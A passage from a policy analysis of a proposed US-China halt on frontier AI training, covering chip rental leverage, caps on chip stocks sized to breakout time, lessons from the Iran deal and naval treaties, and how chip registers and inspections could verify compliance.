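Some people see this insecurity as an advantage for the United States. If Chinese companies rely on American chips that Washington can order shut off, their government has a reason to keep its promises. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, as Bresnick and his co-authors point out, and Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips even for China's own companies. The three authors worry mainly that American hardware helps Chinese models spread, but the same facts suggest that China would struggle to replace a large rental quickly.

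Renting chips is a better way to enforce a halt than selling them, because ending a rental removes computing power the other side is already using. Washington could therefore allow large rentals for chatbots and other permitted work as long as the halt held, and end them if China broke it. This would suit Goldstein and Salib's proposal to exchange throttling for pacing.

The November rule could serve this purpose, because it lets officials grant licences one at a time and presumably refuse to renew them. It also seems connected with diplomacy. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and Bessent, the Treasury secretary, announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

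But the leverage lasts only while Chinese companies rent computing power that Washington could cut off. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". If officials take the same view and refuse every licence, China will rent less computing power and depend on it less. That would lengthen China's breakout time a little, but leave Washington with no rentals to threaten.

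China may also refuse to depend on foreign rentals. It already limits imports of H200s to protect its own chipmakers, and it could limit rentals for the same reason. The arrangement would also be one-sided, because American developers rent mostly from American companies, whose chips Beijing can't switch off. If Washington ended even one rental over Taiwan or tariffs, Chinese leaders would conclude that keeping the halt did not protect their access, and the threat of a cut-off would lose most of its value for enforcing the halt. A deal could reduce that risk by listing the violations that allow a cut-off and requiring Washington to license rentals unless one had occurred.

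## Caps on chip holdings

American export controls limit China's chips but leave American companies free to buy as many as they want. If the two governments wanted to limit both stocks, they would have to agree on a holdings cap, which could take four forms:

| What the cap limits | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A side's total stock | Neither side may hold more than a million H100-equivalents | How a side uses the chips it keeps |
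| Chips outside monitored sites | No unmonitored site may hold more than 16 H100-equivalents | How many chips a side owns |
| New production or imports | Neither side may add more than 100,000 H100-equivalents a year | The stock a side already has |
| The ratio between the sides | The larger stock may be at most five times the smaller | How large both stocks become |

### A total cap sized to a year's warning

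A cap on total stock could guarantee a minimum breakout time. Rearranging the breakout formula gives the largest stock a side could hold:

chips = total FLOP / (breakout time × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Suppose neither side should be able to finish a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in less than a year, which is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. At 50% utilisation, the cap is

5 × 10^26 / (3.15 × 10^7 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 32,000 H100-equivalents.

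Other runs and warning times give these caps:

| Guaranteed breakout time | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 76,000 | 380,000 | 760,000 |
| Three months | 25,000 | 130,000 | 250,000 |
| One year | 6,300 | 32,000 | 63,000 |

All of these caps are far below what companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. China, with about two million, would have to give up over 98% of its chips to get down to 32,000. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even a cap that guaranteed only one month's warning would allow each country little more than half of what the New Carlisle data centre holds today.

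A stock of 32,000 H100s could produce at most about 550 billion tokens a day from a trillion-parameter model. That is about 400 tokens (less than a page) for each person in China, or 1,600 for each American. Under a cap at that level, companies would have to shut down most of the services that a training halt is supposed to allow.

This calculation assumes that a side could use every chip it owns in one run. If it could use only a tenth of them, because the rest were scattered or badly connected, the cap could rise to 320,000, which is still about a sixth of China's stock. But training with 8-bit numbers would be about twice as fast, so the cap would have to fall to 16,000.

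Hidden chips would also undermine such a low cap. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the stock were 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 225,000, seven times what the cap allowed a side to hold openly.

### The Iran deal

Governments have previously capped equipment to guarantee a year's warning. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set limits meant to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and could use only 5,060 for enrichment. It also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms.

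The deal needed both limits because producing low-enriched uranium takes most of the work of making weapons-grade material. With 10 tonnes of it, Iran could have quickly made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, even with few centrifuges. A partly trained model similarly reduces the work left to do. If a halt allowed runs of up to 10^26 FLOP, a side could stop just below the limit, save the model and later continue training it to 5 × 10^26. It would have done a fifth of the training legally, and a cap of 32,000 chips would then give less than ten months' warning. Scher and colleagues' draft partly addresses this by limiting further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP.

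Iran could accept such tight limits because it hardly needed enrichment for civilian purposes. Russia supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power station, so shutting down centrifuges did not reduce Iran's electricity supply. But companies answer customers' questions and write software using chips that could also train a forbidden model, so an equally tight cap on chips would do far more economic harm.

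The deal also "barely made it two years", according to Astral Codex Ten, which argues that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The United States left in May 2018, and Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019. By early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. The year's warning under the deal had protected other countries against a sudden attempt to build a bomb, but once the deal collapsed Iran could rebuild its capacity openly.

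### Sixteen chips outside monitored sites

For companies to continue serving users, a halt has to let them keep far more chips than a one-year cap allows and restrict how they use those chips. Scher and colleagues take this approach. Under Article V of their draft, each country may own any number of chips but must move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site within 120 days.

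Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, also needs monitoring, however slow its chips are. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough memory to train a model of about 80 billion parameters.

Scher and colleagues set the cap at 16 H100s mainly to fit their limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which training requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where it is banned outright. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, few of whom own that many chips. The cap also has to be high enough for inspectors to enforce. In the draft's commentary, they write that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and those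 with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They say a cap of 16 would be challenging to enforce, but that it might still have to fall to eight.

One objection is that a cap of 16 H100s is far too low. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run, and runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would still take about 50 years to train a model as capable as today's best, so a cap of 64 would seem safe.

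The main disagreement is about which training runs to prevent. The draft sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used by the run in the objection, and 64 H100s could reach that in six months. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms lasts only about two years at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume. After six years of such gains, the 16 chips could train a model that matches today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP model in under three years.

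The objection is stronger against a halt with a looser training limit. If the halt banned training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, a cap of 1,600 H100-equivalents per unmonitored site would give the same two-year margin as a cap of 16 with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding sites that exceeded the higher cap, and far fewer universities and small companies would need monitoring.

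A limit per site doesn't stop someone from using many small sites. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each would hold 16,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in under a day if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft forbids owners to link such sites or rotate chips between them, and it bans research on training across scattered sites. Technical obstacles have also limited decentralised training so far. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run.

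### What monitoring can't replace

A cap on total chip holdings limits how fast a side can train even after everyone knows it has broken the halt. Monitoring can reveal cheating but doesn't slow it. For example, a government with two million H100-equivalents in monitored sites could expel the inspectors and, if it could link all the chips, finish a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about six days.

Two rules in Article VII of the draft could provide some of that protection without removing the chips. The first requires the owner to switch chips off if inspectors can't be sure the chips are doing only permitted work, and inspectors then check that they stay off. The second lets the joint technical body restrict the speed of the connections between chips. Slow connections would effectively limit the chips to inference.

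A cap could apply only to well-connected chips. Each side might keep millions of chips for its chatbots, in groups large enough to hold one model but with only slow links between groups, and no more than 32,000 in clusters that could train efficiently. To use the rest for banned training, a government would first have to install new cables and switches. Nobody has shown how long that would take in a large data centre, and a side could prepare by storing the equipment nearby, so inspectors would have to look for network switches as well as chips. Slowly connected chips could still produce practice attempts for use in training. But this cap would interfere with permitted services much less than a cap of 32,000 on all chips.

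### Limits on new chips

A cap on production or imports limits the growth of chip stocks without reducing existing ones. Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets production continue only where inspectors can track each new chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored site. It also allows the agreement's Executive Council to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a stockpile that would help a country build superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement.

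The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could impose a production limit only if both agreed. A side whose factories were catching up could therefore block it. That makes the production limit much weaker than the limit on unmonitored clusters, which is part of the text and would apply from the start.

A limit that allowed companies only to replace failed chips would eliminate most AI chip production. If 5% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents failed each year, factories would have to supply 750,000 annually. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled in 2025, which means that companies added about 10 million. Output would therefore have to fall by more than 90%. The factories would still exist, so chipmakers could return to full production soon after a halt collapsed.

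The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because a country could otherwise join the agreement, build up its factories and then leave. Members may normally sell chips to one another, but they need the council's consent to sell equipment. Scher and colleagues also considered banning new chips altogether, but rejected the idea because people would lose the benefits of using the chips and inspectors would still have to watch the factories.

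Import caps are easier to impose because the exporting country can act alone, but they limit only one side. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped exports of computing power to a middle tier of countries. It would also have required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). Allies and partners objected strongly (CNAS, 2025), and President Trump dropped the rule.

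### Plan A's rules on chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A controls who gets new chips but lets the total grow enormously. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need further permission to resell chips.

Plan A's supplement on computing power, as quoted by Forethought, gives growth of about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. Plan A therefore sets no useful cap on the total for the first few years, and relies on inspection, limits on what developers may train, and the threat of destroying the data centres of anyone who cheats.

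In the same figures, the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. The ratio between the United States and China would fall from 10:1 to less than 2:1, which Beijing would like but Washington would find very hard to accept. The shift is partly deliberate, since *AI 2040* calls for dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

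*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. It reports that, later in the scenario, countries hold economic growth to one doubling a year through "compute cap-and-trade". In such a scheme, a government caps total compute, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets companies buy and sell them. The permits go to whoever will pay most, so officials don't have to judge each company's needs. In a halt between rivals, each country would have to stop its companies from selling permits to the other's, because a sale from an American company to a Chinese one would change the balance of compute between the countries.

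The planners would extend the cap to ordinary electronics if necessary. They estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, if production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments might need to apply cap-and-trade to those too, or have their chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI.

Some people close to the project support a stricter version. A commenter on *AI 2040* proposes a "Plan A*" that would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the chip supply to slow progress. The commenter thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of follow-up projects, says that limiting AI mainly through computing power would be easier to enforce than the published plan. But developers would have less computing power to spend on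 safer methods.

### Ratios and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known attempt to fix a ratio between rivals. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It limited aircraft carriers to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, the same 5:3 ratio. Because the treaty stated the ratio in tons, it also stopped the fleets from growing, which a ratio alone would have allowed as long as they all grew in proportion.

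The present ratio of about 7:1 between American and Chinese chips makes a similar bargain difficult, because negotiators can't both preserve the American lead and give the two countries equal warning. If China could hold 32,000 H100-equivalents and the United States seven times as many, China would need a year for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run and the United States only 52 days. If the United States could hold only 32,000, China would get fewer than 5,000 and would need seven years for the same run. At the naval ratio of 5:3, with the weaker side holding 32,000, the weaker side would need a year and the stronger about seven months.

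In return for Japan accepting a lower limit on its fleet, the three Pacific powers promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. A Chinese government that accepted a smaller chip allowance would presumably want something in return too, perhaps chipmaking equipment.

A cap on chips would steer money towards whatever it didn't cover, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did with warships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but not how many a navy could build, so the navies built many right at the limit. The powers didn't cap total cruiser tonnage until the London treaty of 1930, which France and Italy never fully accepted.

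### Counting unlike chips

A cap on chip holdings needs an agreed unit, just as the naval powers had to agree on what a ton was. They settled on a ship's displacement without fuel. The obvious unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, but analysts define it differently. Scher and colleagues base it on the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion. Most chips get roughly the same score either way, because they run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Google's older TPU v4 doesn't, so it counts as 0.28 H100-equivalents by the first definition and 0.14 by the second. A company with 100,000 of them would therefore hold 28,000 H100-equivalents by the first definition and 14,000 by the second.

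Neither method counts memory, which matters more for some limits than for others. Based on processing speed alone, a site could hold 106 of Nvidia's slowed-down H20 chips without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the draft's memory rule would allow only 13.

Ignoring memory could be an advantage in a cap on total stock. A side limited to 32,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 213,000 H20s, with a combined memory speed about eight times that of 32,000 H100s. Memory speed usually limits inference, so the H20s could serve several times as many users, while their combined arithmetic speed would still imply a breakout time of a year. Governments could encourage such holdings by setting the cap in arithmetic speed and judging how many chips a side needs for permitted uses with a measure of inference capacity, such as the index that Epoch AI published in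 November.

### How a cap ages

A cap on the number of chips loosens as owners replace old chips with better ones. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, 32,000 new ones would equal 143,000 H100s after five years. A cap in megawatts also loosens, though inspectors can check it by measuring a data centre's power supply from outside. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing power per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power allowed under the cap would more than quadruple in five years. A cap in H100-equivalents doesn't loosen in this way.

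Better algorithms weaken every kind of cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap that guarantees a year's warning before a rival trains a model as capable as today's best would have to fall from 32,000 H100-equivalents to about 11,000 after one year and 1,200 after three. The limit for an unmonitored site would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in three years, and a year or two later inspectors would have to monitor powerful gaming computers.

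The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft is meant to prevent this, and it also covers research on faster AI chips and better ways to make them. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the limit on unmonitored clusters at once in an emergency, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that experts meet regularly to revise limits on computing. The experts would run a broad set of tests on new models and lower a limit when a model reached a known score with less computing than before. During a halt, they would have few large new models to test and would have to rely on smaller ones.

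If the cap were revised often, a company that bought chips legally one year might have to give them up the next, and a government could suspect that its rival had proposed a lower limit for commercial reasons. A schedule agreed in advance would be more predictable, but its limits would be wrong if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected.

### What to do with surplus chips

A cap of 32,000 H100-equivalents would leave American owners with a surplus of more than ten million, worth over $300 billion at $30,000 each, though older chips would sell for less. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public use if it compensates the owners. Selling the surplus abroad would cost less than compensating them, but countries outside the halt could then train forbidden models on the chips or rent them back to their former owners.

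Chips in sealed storage can be used again when the halt ends. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities around the world. But the other side would get less warning of a breach than it would with crated chips that have no data centre ready for them, because the owner could put the stored chips straight back into the data centres it had emptied to comply. The two sides could lengthen the warning by storing the chips far from those data centres, perhaps in a third country, and by removing the network equipment as well.

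Destruction is harder to reverse but needs careful supervision. The naval treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Their owners had six months to make them unfit for war and 18 months to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets. Scrapping chips is easier to fake than scrapping a battleship, so Scher and colleagues' draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It also forbids the resale of parts without permission.

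The treaty also let the United States and Japan convert some unfinished battlecruisers and battleships into aircraft carriers, which proved more useful in the next war than the ships they replaced. Owners of surplus AI chips might similarly ask to keep them for weather forecasting or other scientific work. Governments could allow this at monitored sites, but the chips would still have to count toward the cap, because their owner could use them for AI training again by changing the software.

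Storage suits a halt of a year or two, when the chips will still be valuable at the end. For a halt of a decade, destroying the chips costs less than it seems to, because companies would probably have replaced them anyway. If the halt also limits production, destruction costs more, because few new chips would be available as replacements. Old chips would also remain a large part of what either side could use in a breakout, and the seals on stored chips would have to hold for the whole ten years.

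## Registers of chips and the chips they miss

Neither side can enforce a cap on chips without knowing how many the other holds. Each government could keep a chip register, a record of who holds which AI chips and where, and open it to the other government or to a joint body. A register would be useful even without a cap, because the two sides could argue about whether a buyer declared a purchase, which is simpler than arguing about what the purchase is for.

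If the halt covers only training, American officials have to guess why the Chinese company in the earlier example ordered 100,000 H100-equivalents and how many it really needs. If the halt includes a register of chips, they only have to find out whether the company declared them. If it did, the purchase is allowed and inspectors know where to look. If it didn't, China has broken the agreement, whatever the company meant to do with the chips. Inspectors can prove that violation by finding a single rack of unlisted H100s, while evidence of intent is rarely so clear.

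A register doesn't limit anything by itself. A side could declare five million new chips and stay within the rules while its breakout time for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run fell to about two days. The two sides would still need a cap, or monitoring of what the declared chips do. They would also have to tolerate honest mistakes. A register of ten million chips with one wrong entry in a thousand would contain 10,000 errors. The agreement could give each side a few weeks to correct small errors, but an unlisted building full of linked chips wouldn't count as one.

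### The duties in Article V

Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored site. It also sets up a register of chips. Within 120 days, each country must give the joint technical body an inventory of the chips in its clusters, with their serial numbers and locations, and must update it every 90 days. Before anyone moves chips, the country must give 14 days' notice and get approval. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision.

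Under these rules, the technical body would hear about the Chinese company's 100,000 chips at least two weeks before they left the factory. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers of the chips shipped with those of the chips that arrived. The chips would then appear in China's next update and stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction.

The notice of transfers is more valuable than the 90-day update because a country could assemble a cluster, finish a forbidden run and take the cluster apart between two updates. A hundred thousand H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. The first 120 days are also a weak point, because a side with a million H100s could complete about ten runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP before its first inventory was due.

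The institute where Scher and colleagues work published a similar draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. The draft's notes suggest that countries declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. The early deadlines look realistic because, according to the notes, governments could probably locate large data centres within days or weeks. But small clusters are the easiest to hide, and their owners would have the most time to do it.

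The same notes explain why the register leaves out single chips and very small groups. Governments would make only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice anyone gathering loose chips into a new cluster. Registering every such chip is another option, but according to the notes, few should be missing once all the clusters are listed. Leaving out loose chips is reasonable if the halt relies on monitoring clusters, but a cap on each side's total would have to include them.

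### Checking the chips on the list

The simplest check is to inspect data centres in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they notice at least one missing is

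1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If only 100 chips were missing, the same sample would expose the gap just 26% of the time, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%.

Inspectors also have to know they are looking at the right chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the House science committee about a trick that The Information uncovered in December 2024. When smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. A printed number is therefore weak evidence. Inspectors could read each chip's ID electronically, and they could arrive without warning, since the smugglers needed time to make the labels.

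Inspectors can roughly check a site's declaration from outside by measuring its electricity use. A site that declares 20,000 H100s should draw about 28 megawatts. If it draws 70, the extra power is enough for another 30,000. Ordinary computers could also be using that power, but the difference would justify a visit.

The United States and Russia kept a register of this kind for nuclear weapons. Under the New START treaty of 2010, they gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, exchanged databases every six months and allowed each other up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while a register of AI chips would have to cover millions of much smaller objects.

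Scher and Thiergart also propose a register of what chips do. A data centre would record every job its chips ran, and the other side would rerun a sample to check the records. The operator would then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so it would have to account for about 94% of them to rule out a run spread over the whole year. With a million H100s, it would have to account for more than 99%. The reruns would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

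### Location checks built into chips

A chip could also report where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply four milliseconds after sending its message, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away by cable. That could put it in Malaysia but not in China. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

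Each chip signs its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Malaysia to answer the messages while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in a crate or hidden, so the agreement would need a rule for such cases, such as a visit to any site where more than a few chips had stopped replying.

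The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones might be ready within months. They suggest that engineers could fit such mechanisms to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Starting a simple register early would therefore allow better checks sooner.

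Congress is considering whether to require such checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the location of advanced AI chips to be verified by inspections, company statements or location signals. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

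In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

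In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, criticises the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the department could choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Rehman points out that owners who can predict an inspection can move incriminating equipment first. The serial-number trick supports that concern. The bill also requires reliable checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the department a lot of discretion.

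Even a strict version would provide only part of the register that a halt needs. The bill covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not cover a cluster in Texas, and it can't bind Huawei. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further in one respect. Rhodium Group noted that it would have required data-centre providers to track and regularly report where they deployed advanced chips. China would gain little from a register that let Washington locate China's foreign chips but didn't let Beijing locate American ones.

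### Finding chips that are not on the list

Counting, sampling and location signals all start from chips that somebody has declared. To find the others, investigators can begin with the number of chips that factories have made:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared

Checking declarations against manufacturers' records works better for AI chips than for most goods, because so few companies make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Its production records would be a strong check on both countries' declarations if Chinese officials could see them too. For Huawei chips made in China, American officials would need the same access to Chinese factories.

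Subtracting registered chips from total production gives an estimate of the missing chips that is only as accurate as the records. With about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, investigators who knew total production only to within 5% could be wrong by 800,000. Knowing it to within 1% would reduce the error to 160,000. Factory records might be that accurate for recent chips, but they would not show who had the missing ones.

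Sales records can help officials spot undeclared chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used sellers' public filings to estimate that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies (range 395,000 to 570,000). If China declared only 250,000, American officials could ask about at least 145,000 more. But if China had bought 570,000 and declared 395,000, the filings would not expose the difference. The undeclared 175,000 could finish a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 66 days.

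Governments can also look for hidden data centres, but Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and better methods of distributed training would let many small sites work as one. Investigators can follow large payments, interview technicians who build data centres, and protect employees who report violations. The notes on If Anyone Builds It concede that these methods may fail if a government deliberately undermines the search on its own territory. For that case, MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, relies on foreign intelligence and on inspections that can begin within 24 hours of a credible suspicion.

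### The undeclared remainder

Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that this figure depends on most chips being in enormous data centres and on customer records that lead to many of the rest. The missing 1.5% would include chips in other countries and chips that nobody was deliberately hiding, so the figure is compatible with the planners' estimate that one country's secret project could divert about 0.5%.

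What these shares amount to depends on the size of the stock. If it has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for the period since 2022, the 16 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 will be about 53 million by the end of 2026:

| World stock | Share missed | H100-equivalents missed | Time for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million | 0.5% | 80,000 | 145 days |
| 16 million | 1.5% | 240,000 | 48 days |
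| 53 million | 0.5% | 265,000 | 44 days |
| 53 million | 1.5% | 795,000 | 15 days |

These times assume that one owner holds all the missing chips and has linked them well, which would be hard to do in secret. With servers and cooling, 240,000 H100s need more than 300 megawatts. Intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, so a careful owner would keep each site smaller than that. A single site with 10,000 H100s would take about 230 days to complete a 10^26 FLOP run and more than three years to complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. Linking two dozen such sites would be faster, but would lose some efficiency and create more traffic that others could notice.

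The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025. To miss no more than 1.5% of the world's 16 million, investigators would have to find at least 420,000 of the smuggled ones, or nearly two-thirds, even if they found every chip elsewhere. Beijing's help and an amnesty for owners would make that easier, but both depend on the agreement already working.

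The technology is not ready either. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI 2040 project's own assessment describes core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years.

Scher and colleagues argue that the number of missed chips matters more than their share of the world's stock. Suppose that governments miss 240,000 chips when a halt begins but track every new chip. If the world's stock then grows 2.5-fold a year, the missing share falls from 1.5% to about 0.24% after two years, but the missed chips could still finish the same forbidden training run in 48 days.

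Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium, because a small share of a plant's output can be enough for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing without anyone being sure.

A secret project's share of the world's chips matters more if lawful development continues. Under Plan A, companies keep training better models in monitored data centres, so a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would probably fall behind them. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners calculated such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. During a full halt, the best lawful models do not improve. If a secret 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run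 produced a better model, that model could remain the world's most capable until the halt ended.

The planners' decade and the 48 days in the table are compatible because one large training run doesn't produce superintelligence, which would presumably take many rounds of experiments and training. A register that misses 240,000 chips might therefore be good enough for a halt meant to delay superintelligence by a few years, but not for one meant to ensure that neither side ever trains above the limit.

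### Secrets, targets and surveillance

A company's chip inventory shows where and how quickly it is expanding. A record of what the chips do would reveal much more, perhaps including research methods. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement, and Friedman warns that governments could use inspections to gather intelligence. Friedman also doubts that China's political system is suited to disclosing military-linked work truthfully.

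The governments could limit what each side learns. Companies could report confidentially to a joint body, as in the amnesty for smuggled chips, and location checks could show which region a chip was in without revealing the building. Each side could also give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list. The fingerprint would reveal none of the entries, but it would no longer match the list if anyone changed one. When inspectors chose a site, the owner would disclose only that part of the list, and the inspectors could check that part against the fingerprint. This would stop a government from rewriting its declaration just before a visit, but not from leaving chips off the original list.

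Protecting information about what chips do is harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing their secrets, but it is a working draft that asks experts to find its mistakes. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* adds that such equipment must not give hackers new ways in, and describes the field as tiny and short of people and money. The governments could begin with a register of chips and their locations, then add records of use later. They would know less at first but have fewer secrets to protect.

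A list of locations could also help an attacker. Friedman makes this criticism of Plan A's deliberately exposed data centres, which might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. A register alone creates less danger, because foreign intelligence services probably already know where the largest data centres are. They would learn most about small sites and military ones. Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other where their missile silos were, but each also had submarines that the other couldn't find. A country that honestly declares all its chips has no comparable reserve of hidden computing power.

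Critics of Plan A have also compared its chip rules to those of a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines similarly, by registering and inspecting the factories and pharmacies that handle them, without watching everybody else. An H100 costs about $40,000, so almost no private person would come under the rules by accident. This is a good answer as long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of AI chips.

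### Chips outside the agreement

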